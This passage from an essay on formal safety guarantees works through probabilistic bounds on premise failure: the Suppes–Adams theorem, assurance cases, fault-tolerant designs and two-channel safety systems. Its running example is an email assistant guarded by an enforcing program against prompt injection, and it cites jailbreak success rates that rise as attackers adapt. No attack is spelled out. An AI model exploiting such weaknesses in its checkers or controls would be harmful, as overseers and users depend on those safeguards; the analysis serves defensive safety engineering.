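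Engineers can make soundness more likely by loosening the model, much as seL4's developers weakened their premise about the compiler. A temperature limit of 70 is more likely to hold than a limit of 50, and it still proves that the equipment stays below 80. A limit of 200 is even more likely to hold, but it allows 150, so it proves nothing about safety. A useful limit lies between the highest temperature the equipment actually reaches and the lowest one that is dangerous. If the equipment sometimes reaches 79, that range leaves almost no margin.

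Specifications can also be too loose. In *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin (2019) refutes the claim that verification is impossible by choosing a specification logically equivalent to "true". Every real program on every real machine meets it, and the proof takes one step, but nobody learns anything from the guarantee even though it is certain.

The radar at Thule shows how a system can lack a model that is both sound and strong enough to support a useful proof. Suppose the designers had wanted to prove that the system would raise the alarm only for missiles. A model in which harmless objects could produce any pattern of echoes would have been sound, but under that model no echo could prove that a missile was coming. A model that allowed harmless echoes only from a list of known objects might have supported a proof, but echoes from the moon would have made the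 model false.

Looseness can also build up during a calculation. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, then $x - x$ is always 0. The simplest method of calculating with ranges treats the two occurrences of $x$ as unrelated, so it gives a range from $0 - 1 = -1$ to $1 - 0 = 1$. Over many steps, such ranges can widen until they rule out nothing. More careful methods track how the quantities depend on each other, but take more computation. Omohundro, commenting on Ammann's post, agrees that bounding the behaviour of transformers, the networks behind current language models, is unlikely to be practical.

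Omohundro would instead place a simple checker between the AI system and the world, like the email assistant's enforcing program. Even a very loose model of one component, such as the assumption that a language model may write anything, can be useful if a simple rule controls what that component does to the world. This caution inconveniences the user when the assistant refuses to send a payslip to a new accountant.

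Nobody has found an equally simple rule for the effects of words on people. One commenter asked Ammann for a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that no message shorter than $N$ bits can manipulate people, but acknowledged that nobody knows a good value for $N$ and that the timing of an answer could also carry information. Ammann does not recommend the approach for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do, and prefers uses such as electrical grids and supply chains.

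Hatfield-Dodds is frustrated that advocates, often different ones, point to well-understood closed domains to argue that guarantees are feasible and to the dangers of AI in general to argue that they are necessary. Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations can be feasible without being vacuous. That is too sweeping, since the temperature limit and the email assistant are both counterexamples if their premises hold. But they are easy cases and do not show that anyone can do the same for the systems that worry people most.

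Defenders have also accepted models and estimates that fall short of soundness. Ammann praises a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The simulation approximated the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. Nobody has proved a limit on the approximation's error, so Ammann would rely on a monitor to catch deviations.

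ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), the plan for a British government research programme, extends the programme "beyond sound bounds" to some estimates with only asymptotic guarantees, meaning that they approach a correct bound as the computer does more work. Ammann acknowledges that nobody can fully trust such an estimate at any given moment, because the calculation may have missed some possibilities.

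### Where the two sides part

The two sides disagree on several questions of fact. One is how much of a system's total risk lies in the part a proof can cover, which for software on Mars missions may be a fifth. Another is whether engineers can list everything a sound model must allow, or whether, as Smith puts it, "there will always be another moon-rise". They also disagree on whether a stated premise is easier to test than the whole system's behaviour, and on whether people keep testing the premise once they have a proof. For AI, they disagree on how many valuable uses leave enough room between normal and dangerous behaviour for anyone to prove anything with a loose model.

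Hatfield-Dodds has also bet money on a related question, involving a mechanical lock that comes with a proof that nobody can pick it. The bet is with someone who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and it arose in the comments on *Provably Safe AI*, a summary of a 2024 discussion between Ben Goldhaber and Steve Omohundro. Hatfield-Dodds wins if nobody has verified such a design and made at least three copies by the end of 2026. If someone has, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick the lock, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if one of them succeeds.

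Hatfield-Dodds staked $10,000 against $1,000. Ignoring draws, that is a good bet only for someone who thinks the chance of winning is above about 91 percent. Another commenter expected much of the difficulty to be in defining "pick a lock", because any definition would have unanticipated holes.

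## How doubts about premises add up to total risk

Critics and defenders of formal guarantees disagree about how likely the premises are to be false. Probability theory can't settle that disagreement, but it does set an upper limit on the doubt about the conclusion once someone has estimated the doubt about each premise.

### The theorem of Suppes and Adams

Suppose a conclusion $C$ follows by valid reasoning from the premises $A_1, \dots, A_n$. Write $U(C) = 1 - P(C)$ for the uncertainty of $C$. Then:

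$$U(C) \le U(A_1) + U(A_2) + \dots + U(A_n)$$

In *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, Suppes (1966) proved a version of this result. If each of the $n$ premises has an uncertainty of at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion has a probability of at least $1 - n\varepsilon$. The philosopher Ernest Adams built a logic of uncertain premises on this result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) states the result in the general form above.

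Valid reasoning never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, so if $C$ is false, at least one premise is false. The probability that at least one premise is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that each is false, because the sum counts every case in which some premise is false, and counts a case twice if two premises are false.

Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, illustrates the proof with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, which stand for the probabilities of two premises. The matches have a combined length of 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7 to fit lengthwise in the box. The probability that both premises are true is therefore at least 0.7, and the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most 0.3, the sum of the premises' uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.2.

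The theorem applies only to valid reasoning, as another of Edgington's examples shows. Suppose Mary has a 90 percent chance of getting a higher mark than John in a test, and John has an 80 percent chance of getting a higher mark than Sue. Then Mary has at least a 70 percent chance of getting a higher mark than Sue. But if those are their chances of winning at tennis, nothing follows about Mary and Sue, because Mary can beat John and John can beat Sue while Sue beats Mary. This supports Rushby's demand that every step above the evidence be deductive, because when a step is merely suggestive, good evidence for the premises doesn't limit the doubt about the conclusion.

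### When the doubts add up in full

In a lottery with a million tickets and exactly one winner, the statement "ticket 1 will lose" has an uncertainty of one in a million, and so does the same statement about every other ticket. Together the million statements imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false and so has an uncertainty of 1. The uncertainties of the premises also add up to 1, so this example reaches the theorem's limit.

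The conclusion's risk reaches its upper limit, the sum of the premises' risks, when no two premises can be false together and the conclusion is false whenever any premise is. Suppes proved that this limit cannot be lowered in general, using a series of events in which each can fail only if all the earlier ones have occurred. If the premises are statistically independent, some failures overlap and the total risk is a little smaller. In that case, if each of the $n$ premises has a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$, the conclusion has a probability of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$.

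*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) compares two ways to calculate confidence in a claim in an assurance case. One adds up the doubts about the claim's premises and subtracts the total from 100 percent, and the other multiplies the premises' probabilities. If the claim rests on six premises, each 99 percent certain, both methods give 94 percent. If each premise is 90 percent certain, adding gives 40 percent and multiplying gives 53 percent.

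Multiplying is right only if the premises are independent, and often they aren't. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system that has to keep its tasks apart in both memory and time. These are separate premises, but one operating system kernel may enforce both, so a single kernel fault could falsify both. Bloomfield and Rushby expect any good estimate to lie between the results of multiplying and adding. That range seems too narrow, because when premises tend to fail together, the chance that at least one is false can be smaller than either result. If all the failures coincide, it equals the largest single doubt. The sum is a safe upper limit in all these cases, so it is useful to people who don't know how their premises are related.

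### Premises the conclusion can do without

The sum of the premises' uncertainties can be far too high an estimate of the conclusion's uncertainty if some premises are not needed or can substitute for each other. Adams and Levine's *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* began the systematic study of how much uncertainty each premise adds to the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their refinement with four premises, $p$, $q$, $r$ and $s$, and the conclusion "$p$, and either $q$ or $r$". The uncertainties are 1/11 for $p$, 2/11 each for $q$ and $r$, and 4/11 for $s$.

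For an email assistant, $p$ might be the premise that the labels are right. Premises $q$ and $r$ might be that the first and second of two enforcing programs work, where either program is enough to stop a forbidden message. The very doubtful premise $s$ might be that the language model resists every prompt injection.

Adding all four uncertainties gives a limit of 9/11. But the conclusion follows without $s$, so the uncertainty of $s$ does not count and the limit falls to 5/11. The email assistant's proof has the same advantage because it has no premise about how the language model reacts to a message.

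The limit is still too high, because the conclusion survives if only one of $q$ and $r$ is false. To allow for this, call a set of premises essential if the conclusion no longer follows once the whole set is removed, and minimal if no smaller part of it is essential. Here the minimal essential sets are $\{p\}$ and $\{q, r\}$. A premise's degree of essentialness, $E$, is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal essential set that contains it, or 0 if none does. So $E(p) = 1$, $E(q) = E(r) = 1/2$ and $E(s) = 0$. The refined theorem weights each uncertainty by this degree:

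$$U(C) \le \sum_i E(A_i)\,U(A_i)$$

In the example:

$$1 \cdot \tfrac{1}{11} + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{2}{11} + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{2}{11} + 0 \cdot \tfrac{4}{11} = \tfrac{3}{11}$$

The half weights work because $q$ and $r$ cause a failure only when both are false, and their weights then add up to one. The theorem allows for the worst case, in which the two enforcing programs always fail together, perhaps because they share a bug. If they failed independently, the probability that both are faulty would be only 4/121, and the limit would fall from about 27 percent to about 12 percent. A backup therefore lowers the risk much more if different people wrote it in a different way.

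### From a false premise to actual harm

If a premise is false, the proof no longer applies, but harm may not follow. A mislabeled tax return may sit in the inbox for years without anyone trying to extract it. Bounding the risk of harm therefore requires multiplying the probability that each premise is false by the chance that harm follows if it is.

Let $H$ be the event that harm occurs in some period, such as a year. Either all the premises are true or at least one is false, so:

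$$P(H) = P(H \wedge \text{all true}) + P(H \wedge \text{at least one false})$$

The first term on the right is at most $P(H \mid \text{all true})$, the probability of harm given that all the premises are true. The second is at most the sum, over the premises, of the probability that harm occurs and that premise is false. Writing each of those as a product gives the bound:

$$P(H) \le P(H \mid \text{all true}) + \sum_i P(\neg A_i)\,P(H \mid \neg A_i)$$

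If the theorem rules out harm completely, $P(H \mid \text{all true})$ is zero. It is above zero if the guarantee only limits the probability of harm. It can also be above zero if the proof relies on an unlisted premise, since harm can then occur even when every listed premise is true.

Let $r_0$ again be the risk of harm without the guarantee and $r_1$ the risk with it. Concentration has reduced risk if $r_1 < r_0$. Nobody knows $r_1$ exactly, but an upper bound on $r_1$ that is below $r_0$ is enough to show this. An upper bound above $r_0$ doesn't settle the question, because $r_1$ may be far below the bound.

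### The email assistant in numbers

The following numbers are invented. Suppose people have examined the assistant's four premises and estimate the probability that each will turn out false at some time in a year of use:

- The enforcing program runs as modelled: 0.5 percent.
- The written policy matches what the user wants: 5 percent.
- Incoming data carries the right labels: 2 percent.
- No other channel leads out: 1 percent.

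If any false premise is certain to cause a breach, the year's risk is at most the sum of the premises' chances of being false, 8.5 percent. If the premises are also independent, the chance that at least one is false is 8.3 percent, so the sum overstates the risk by only 0.2 percentage points.

The 2 percent figure for the labels is demanding because it means a 98 percent chance that no private item gets the wrong label all year. A labeller that is right on 98 percent of items would almost certainly falsify the premise within a few hundred items. To make 2 percent realistic, the designers would probably have to label everything private unless they had a strong reason not to, which would stop some harmless messages from being sent.

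Now suppose another assistant has no enforcing program. Its developers have trained the language model to resist prompt injection, and a true 0.1 percent of attacks succeed, each independently of the others. The chance of at least one breach in $n$ attacks is:

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n$$

| Attacks in the year | Tested assistant: chance of a breach | Guaranteed assistant: upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 8.5% |
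| 89 | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 8.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 8.5% |

The two columns are equal at about 89 attacks, where $0.999^n$ falls to 0.915. On these numbers, the guarantee demonstrably reduces risk for a user who faces more attacks than that, but the comparison is inconclusive for a user who faces 50.

The bound stays at 8.5 percent because the proof covers every message, however many arrive. Bloomfield and Rushby use a similar formula for aircraft. If $c$ is the probability that a system has no dangerous fault, and $f$ is its probability of failing on each use if it does have one, the chance of surviving $n$ independent uses is:

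$$c + (1 - c)(1 - f)^n$$

This never falls below $c$, however large $n$ becomes. For the email assistant, $c$ is at least 91.5 percent if the estimates cover the whole year.

The table also understates the risk of the tested assistant, whose 0.1 percent covers only attacks on the language model. That assistant can also misunderstand what its user wants or leak data through a forgotten channel, just as the guaranteed one can. If these risks are again 5 percent and 1 percent, and independent of the attacks, the guaranteed assistant has the lower total risk after fewer than 30 attacks.

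### Attackers who adapt

Real attacks are not independent. In VentureBeat's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards, attackers' success rose from 17.8 percent after one attempt to 78.6 percent after 200. If the attempts were independent, success would have reached that level by the eighth. Some cases are presumably much harder to break than others, so further attempts on the hard ones achieve little.

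The calculation for the tested assistant can therefore overstate its risk over many attacks. In an extreme case, suppose the average rate is 0.1 percent because one in a thousand assistants falls for every attack and the others for none. A user's risk from prompt injection would then be 0.1 percent whether 50 attacks arrived or 10,000, so a bound of 8.5 percent would never show that the guarantee was better.

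By contrast, attackers who learn from their failures raise the risk. A success rate measured with a fixed set of attacks does not apply to someone who rewrites a message after each refusal. If such an attacker raises the rate from 0.1 percent to 1 percent per attempt, and the attempts are still independent, the break-even point falls from 89 attacks to 9.

The same attacker has less effect on the guaranteed assistant's bound. Searching for a false premise makes it more likely that the premise will lead to harm, but the 8.5 percent figure already assumes that any false premise will. The attacker can raise the risk above 8.5 percent only by making false a premise that would otherwise have been true. An attacker can't make a correct program incorrect by sending it mail, but may be able to influence the labels. The 2 percent has to allow for such attempts, and testing the labels on ordinary mail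 gives only weak evidence of whether they would succeed.

Some people object to using any probabilities here because attackers act on purpose. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, compare this objection with an older one, that software fails systematically and so has no meaningful reliability. A program that fails in certain circumstances will fail every time they recur, but nobody knows in advance which circumstances those are or when they will arise, and a probability can express that ignorance. The same reply works for attackers, although an estimate of how often an intelligent opponent will succeed is likely to be much rougher than an estimate of how often a memory chip will fail.

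### Which premise to audit

In the worst-case calculation, doubt about the policy accounts for 5 of the 8.5 percentage points. If the user spends an hour checking the list of addresses and this halves that doubt, the bound falls to 6 percent. A further proof about the enforcing program's code could lower the bound by at most half a percentage point.

The ranking can change when the estimates include how likely each false premise is to cause harm. Suppose most mistakes in the policy concern former contacts to whom the assistant never writes, so that a wrong policy leads to a breach only 10 percent of the time. Suppose also that wrong labels lead to one half the time:

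| Premise | Chance it is false | Chance of a breach if false | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program runs as modelled | 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Policy matches the user's wishes | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Labels are right | 2% | 50% | 1.0% |
| No other channel | 1% | 100% | 1.0% |

The bound is now 3 percent, below the tested assistant's 4.9 percent at 50 attacks. The worst-case bound was too loose to show this. The policy has the largest doubt but is now one of the two least urgent items. The next hour is best used on either the labels or the search for other channels, depending on how much doubt an hour's work would remove from each.

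These extra estimates can also do harm. "It will probably be all right even if the policy is wrong" is easy to write down but hard to check, and a determined attacker may raise the 50 percent for the labels to nearly 100. A cautious auditor would keep the worst-case figure for any premise that an attacker can exploit and lower it only where there is evidence.

A single weak premise can greatly reduce confidence in an otherwise strong case. Bloomfield and Rushby add up the doubts about each premise, so six premises that are each 95 percent certain leave 30 percent doubt, or 70 percent confidence in the claim. If confidence in one of the six drops to 80 percent, confidence in the claim drops to 55 percent. They conclude that all the premises of a claim need similar levels of confidence, which is good advice when each premise would have similar consequences if it were false.

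### Why the number of premises says little

The statement "if the system is safe, it is safe" is a conditional guarantee with one premise and a one-step proof, and it is true of every system. By the Suppes and Adams theorem, its conclusion is at most as uncertain as its premise. But the premise and conclusion are the same statement, so the guarantee moves all the uncertainty into the premise without reducing it.

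Joining the email assistant's four premises with "and" also leaves a single premise, but the doubt about it can still be as high as 8.5 percent. That doubt may be harder to estimate, because a reviewer of the combined premise can easily forget one of its parts.

Suppes thought the theorem reflected a common-sense suspicion of complex arguments with many premises, even when their logic seems impeccable. The suspicion is reasonable if each extra premise brings as much doubt as the others. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a claim that needs four inputs, each of which needs four more, and so on for four levels. If we have 99 percent confidence in each of the 256 inputs at the bottom, multiplying those confidences gives only 7 percent confidence in the claim, and adding up the doubts instead leaves no confidence at all.

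But extra premises can also reduce the total doubt. DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, lets developers of less critical programs argue directly that the code meets the high-level requirements. For more critical programs, they must also write low-level requirements and show that the code meets these and that these meet the high-level ones. The longer argument needs more evidence and contains more claims that could be false, but Bloomfield and Rushby explain that it can still deserve more confidence, because people can check two small steps much more thoroughly than one large one. If the doubt were 10 percent for the large step and 2 percent for each small step, the total would fall from 10 percent to 4.

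They also ask why aircraft are so safe if such calculations give so little confidence in them. Part of their answer is that many faults in aircraft software do no harm. A control program reads its sensors and adjusts the aircraft many times a second, so it usually corrects the effects of one bad calculation within the next few cycles. The chance of harm is therefore small even if there is a considerable chance that a premise is false.

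### When the calculated risk is tiny

Some safety arguments conclude that a disaster has a probability of one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the probability of disaster given that the argument is sound. If $D$ is the disaster and $q$ is the probability that the argument is flawed, the full probability is:

$$P(D) = (1 - q)\,P(D \mid \text{sound}) + q\,P(D \mid \text{flawed})$$

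Suppose a report puts $P(D \mid \text{sound})$ at one in a billion, and its argument seems to have only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw. Suppose also that the chance of disaster is only one in a thousand even if the argument is flawed. The chance that the argument is flawed and disaster happens is then one in a million, about a thousand times the risk the report calculated, so nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

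A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. One of their examples is a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator that some physicists had worried might produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. The analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, but it relied on around 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the total chance of an error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the calculated risk.

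The analysis did have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or other bodies, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed and fixed the flaw when the accelerator had been running for five years. Their corrected argument gave an even lower risk, so the flaw did not mean the accelerator was dangerous.

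Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into those in the theory, the model and the calculation. A proof checker removes most of the doubt about the calculation in a formal guarantee. Doubts about the theory and the model remain, and they can be large even in a serious project by excellent physicists. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Their model left out reactions of one form of lithium, so a flawless proof based on it would have given the same wrong answer.

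Allowing for a flaw in the argument nearly always raises a tiny risk estimate, because almost any probability is higher than one in a billion. Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a flaw can also mean the risk is lower than calculated. The correction matters much less for moderate estimates. If a sound argument gives a 10 percent risk, a small chance of error barely changes the total. Ord and colleagues also allow for error in their own method. Even if there were a 90 percent chance that their method was wrong and the report's one in a billion was right, the remaining 10 percent would raise the overall estimate to about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

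Safety engineers have reached the same result from a different direction. Bloomfield and colleagues consider an expert who will say only that a system's probability of failure per use is below $y$, with a doubt of $x$ about that claim. In the worst case the system always fails if the claim is wrong, so the probability of failure can be as high as:

$$x + y - xy$$

To guarantee a probability of failure below one in a thousand, the doubt $x$ about the claimed failure rate $y$ must be below one in a thousand, however small $y$ is. An expert who is 99 percent sure that the failure rate is one in a billion can therefore guarantee only a probability of failure of about one in a hundred on that basis alone.

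*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) replaces the assumption of certain failure with a worst plausible failure rate. If people are 99 percent confident in a rate of one in a billion, and the worst rate if that claim is wrong is one in a thousand, the bound on the overall rate is about one in 100,000. Proving an even lower rate with the same confidence would hardly change the bound. It falls if people become more confident in the claim or find good reason to think that the system would still be fairly safe if the claim were wrong.

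Such a reason can come from a separate argument. Strigini (2025) describes regulators who welcome additional evidence for a modest failure rate even after a developer has argued for a much lower one. This evidence would be superfluous if the main claim were certain, but it limits the initial risk if the main claim is wrong. Tests can back up a proof in the same way. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, people are 90 percent confident that a program has no dangerous fault, and testing shows that it would fail less than once in 100 uses even if it had one. Together, the confidence and the testing put the probability of failure on the next use below 10 percent of one in 100, or one in 1,000, a figure that neither could justify alone.

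## What happens when a premise fails

Engineers who build fault-tolerant computers, which keep working after some parts fail, have long had to plan for false premises. Their proofs assume a limit on what can break, and hardware failures sometimes exceed it.

### Assumption coverage

These engineers call the probability that a premise holds in the real system its assumption coverage. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, gives a formula from a 1992 paper. Let $X$ be the set of premises and $W$ the event that the system has the property people want. Then:

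$$P(W) = P(W \mid X)\,P(X) + \varepsilon$$

The coverage, $P(X)$, is the probability that the premises $X$ hold, and $\varepsilon$ is the probability that they are false but the system has the property $W$ anyway. A proof that $W$ follows from $X$ makes $P(W \mid X)$ equal to 1, so $P(W) = P(X) + \varepsilon$. If the coverage is 99.9 percent, the proof supports a claim of at most 99.9 percent reliability, however rigorous it is. In *The Fault Hypothesis for the Time-Triggered Architecture*, Kopetz (2004) applies the same limit to a "perfect" fault-tolerant system. He considers the list of faults that the system must tolerate to be the most important document in its design.

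Powell describes coverage as an upper bound on dependability, which is strictly true only if $\varepsilon$ is negligible. A system can survive a false premise, as the earlier bound on harm allowed. But the proof gives no reason to expect it to survive, so anyone relying on $\varepsilon$ needs separate evidence for it.

### Two computers or four

Powell used coverage to compare designs. Suppose a control system consists of identical computers, each of which fails once every five years on average. The system has to work for ten hours without repair. If the computers fail only by crashing, which means that they stop and send nothing more, two are enough to tolerate one failure.

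A unit that can fail in arbitrary ways might keep running and send bad data. Kopetz gives the example of a car with electronic brakes, in which a faulty unit sends a braking command whose timing or voltage is slightly outside the specification. The two left brakes accept the command and the two right brakes do not, so the car turns.

Tolerating one arbitrary failure takes four units. To see why three are too few, suppose unit C sends one value to A and a different value to B. When A and B compare what they received, A cannot determine whether C sent conflicting values or B is passing on a wrong one. A fourth unit provides another report of what C sent, so the working units can all follow the majority. In general, tolerating $k$ failures takes $k+1$ units if all failures are crashes and $3k+1$ if they can be arbitrary. An extra premise can reduce the number. Powell describes GUARDS, a design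 for spacecraft, railways and nuclear propulsion that needs only three units if they can authenticate one another's messages.

Let $q$ be the probability that a given unit fails during the ten hours, which is about 0.000228, and let $p$ be the share of failures that are crashes. Powell's model counts any other kind of failure as fatal to a system designed only for crashes. The two-unit system therefore fails if either unit fails in some other way or if both units fail. The four-unit system fails if any two of its units do, and four units make six pairs. Leaving out very small terms, the probabilities of failure are:

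$$R_2 \approx 2(1-p)q + q^2 \qquad\qquad R_4 \approx 6q^2$$

The two-unit system is safer if $1-p$ is less than $5q/2$, or about 0.00057. It wins, in other words, only if more than about 99.94 percent of failures are crashes. The same model gives these chances of system failure in ten hours:

| Design | 99% of failures are crashes | 99.9% are crashes | All are crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
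| Two units, built for one crash | 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Three units, built for two crashes | 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Four units, built for one arbitrary failure | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Seven units, built for two arbitrary failures | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Assuming that units fail only by crashing lets a system use two computers instead of four and makes the proof easier, but it exposes the system to every failure the premise rules out. If 1 percent of failures are not crashes, the two-unit system is about 15 times as likely to fail as the four-unit one. Adding a third unit increases the risk unless almost all failures are crashes, because that unit can also send bad data. If fewer than half of failures are crashes, even the two-unit system is less safe than a single computer.

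The weaker premise does not always give a safer system either. When every failure is a crash, the four-unit system is six times as likely to fail as the two-unit one. Both proofs also assume that at most one unit fails. Weakening the premise about how units fail requires more units, which makes this other assumption less likely to hold. The developers of seL4, by contrast, could weaken their premise about the compiler without changing the kernel. Powell concludes that more permissive models have higher coverage but "not necessarily higher dependability".

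Babaoglu (1987), in *On the Reliability of Consensus-Based Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing Systems*, had already found counterintuitive effects of this kind. Earlier theory guaranteed correct results as long as the share of faulty processors stayed within a limit. Babaoglu calculated how likely each design was to produce the correct output, taking into account the chance of exceeding that limit.

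In real units, the share of failures that are silent may not reach 99.94 percent. Kopetz reports on more than ten years of experiments in which researchers deliberately caused faults in computers. Units with no error detector had about 50 silent failures for every failure of another kind, or about 98 percent. A local guardian, a device that blocks messages sent at the wrong time, raised the ratio to about 1,000 to 1, or 99.9 percent. With a fully independent guardian, the researchers had seen no non-silent failures.

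Kopetz gives these ratios only as orders of magnitude, and the 99.94 percent threshold applies only to Powell's example. If units failed once in 1,000 hours instead of once in five years, the two-unit design would be better whenever more than about 97.5 percent of failures were crashes. The premise therefore matters most for good hardware, where two crashes in one mission are so unlikely that a rare failure of another kind becomes the main danger. Powell's model also overstates the risk of designs built to handle only crashes, because some bad messages do no harm.

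### One proof, 12,600 configurations

Coverage can vary greatly among systems that rely on the same proofs. *Quantifying the reliability of proven SPIDER group membership service guarantees* (Latronico, Miner and Koopman, 2004) studies SPIDER, a fault-tolerant communication system for aircraft and spacecraft. SPIDER's group membership service keeps the healthy units in agreement about which units are still working. The proofs about this service assume a maximum number of faults of each kind.

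Latronico and colleagues modelled 12,600 possible configurations and calculated how likely each was to exceed that maximum within an hour. The probability ranged from below $10^{-11}$ to above $10^{-3}$. Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. The best configurations were more than 100 times below that limit, and the worst were more than a million times above it. These are possible designs rather than aircraft in service, and a competent engineer would avoid the worst ones. But the theorem holds for every configuration, so nobody could use it to identify which ones to avoid.

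The calculation also helped improve the design. Units can suffer permanent faults or transient ones, such as a memory error after which the unit works normally again. SPIDER's existing strategy was designed for permanent faults, but Latronico and colleagues found that a strategy designed for transient faults did better in most of the cases they examined at the fault rates expected in aerospace. In *Design Time Reliability Analysis of Distributed Fault Tolerance Algorithms*, Latronico and Koopman (2005) explain that a system can fail because it has too many faulty units, or because it excludes units too readily and has too few left. They found that one type of fault usually accounts for most of the probability of failure, so designers can concentrate on that type.

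Such calculations are only as accurate as the fault rates entered into them. Driscoll warns in *Murphy Was an Optimist* that designers call a failure mode "not credible" when its real probability is far higher than the requirements allow. An engineer who enters a rate of zero for that failure mode will calculate high coverage even if the system can't handle it.

### When one false premise is enough

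A premise can be a single point of failure, which is a part whose failure is enough to bring down the whole system. If the email assistant has a forgotten channel to the outside, data can leave through it even if the policy and labels are correct and the enforcing program is verified. Many cryptographic systems assume that the same mathematical problem is hard, and they would all lose their protection if someone found a fast way to solve it.

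A designer can sometimes avoid this by proving the same property from either of two premises, as with the email assistant's two enforcing programs. Powell mentions a method for detecting failed computers that works if either of two assumptions about message timing holds.

Kopetz recommends preparing for the premises to fail. Designers should first list the faults that the system must tolerate without interrupting its essential services, and then list rarer and more severe ones, such as a burst of interference that stops all communication and disables several computers for a short time. For these rarer faults they need a "never give up" strategy for trying to restore the system after the original premises have failed. The proof does not cover this recovery, so it has to be justified separately.

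### A tested channel beside a possibly perfect one

Either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, so many that nobody could plausibly claim it has no faults, so its target was at most one failure per 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, use this arrangement to work out how much a second safeguard adds.

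Their channel A is conventional and tested, and fails on a randomly selected demand with probability $p_A$. Channel B is simple enough that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail on any demand, and $p_B$ is the probability that it is not. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the cautious assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Then:

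$$P(\text{system fails}) \le P(A \text{ fails and } B \text{ is imperfect}) = p_A \, p_B$$

The probabilities can be multiplied because perfection is a property of channel B as a whole and does not vary from one demand to the next. If $p_A$ is known, learning that B has a fault somewhere gives no further information about whether A will fail on a given demand.

This reasoning does not work for two ordinary channels. Suppose 1 percent of demands are hard, and each channel fails on 10 percent of the hard ones and never on the others. Each channel then fails once in 1,000 demands. Multiplying these rates would give one joint failure in a million demands. But even if the channels fail independently on the hard demands, both fail on 1 percent of those, or one in 10,000 demands overall. Experiments have confirmed that separately written programs may not fail independently.

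The two-channel bound also requires that either channel be able to make the system safe on its own, so there must be a safe state, such as a shut-down reactor. Tests of channel A must match the frequency of demands in real operation, and testers must judge the results correctly. Channel B must be free of failures in the real world, which a valid proof doesn't guarantee because the specification may be wrong. If assessors put $p_B$ at one in 1,000, Littlewood and Rushby would attribute most of it to mistakes in the formal statements and gaps in the verification, and only about one in 10,000 to the possibility that the proof software accepted a false theorem.

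Assessors do not know $p_A$ and $p_B$ exactly, and a single mistake may affect both. The same engineers may have misunderstood what both channels are supposed to do, for example. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared causes into a separate probability, $C$, and assume that they always make the system fail. If $P_A^*$ and $P_B^*$ are the assessor's estimates of $p_A$ and $p_B$ without shared causes, the bound becomes:

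$$C + (1-C)\,P_A^* \, P_B^*$$

They consider $10^{-5}$ plausible for $C$ and $10^{-3}$ for each channel, which gives a total of about $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$. Shared causes account for about 91% of that. Making each channel ten times less likely to fail would reduce the total only to about $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$, so the remaining effort should go into finding shared causes.

In the email assistant, the enforcing program could be channel B, with a language model trained to resist prompt injection as channel A. In the earlier invented numbers, the four premises have a combined doubt of 8.5 percent, and each attack has a 0.1 percent chance of fooling the model. If the model follows the same written policy as the program, a mistake in the policy defeats both. The 5 percent doubt about the policy then applies to both channels, so the model's resistance helps only with the other 3.5 percent. Over 50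 attacks, the model has a 4.9 percent chance of being fooled at least once, so the bound on the chance of a breach falls to about 5.2 percent.

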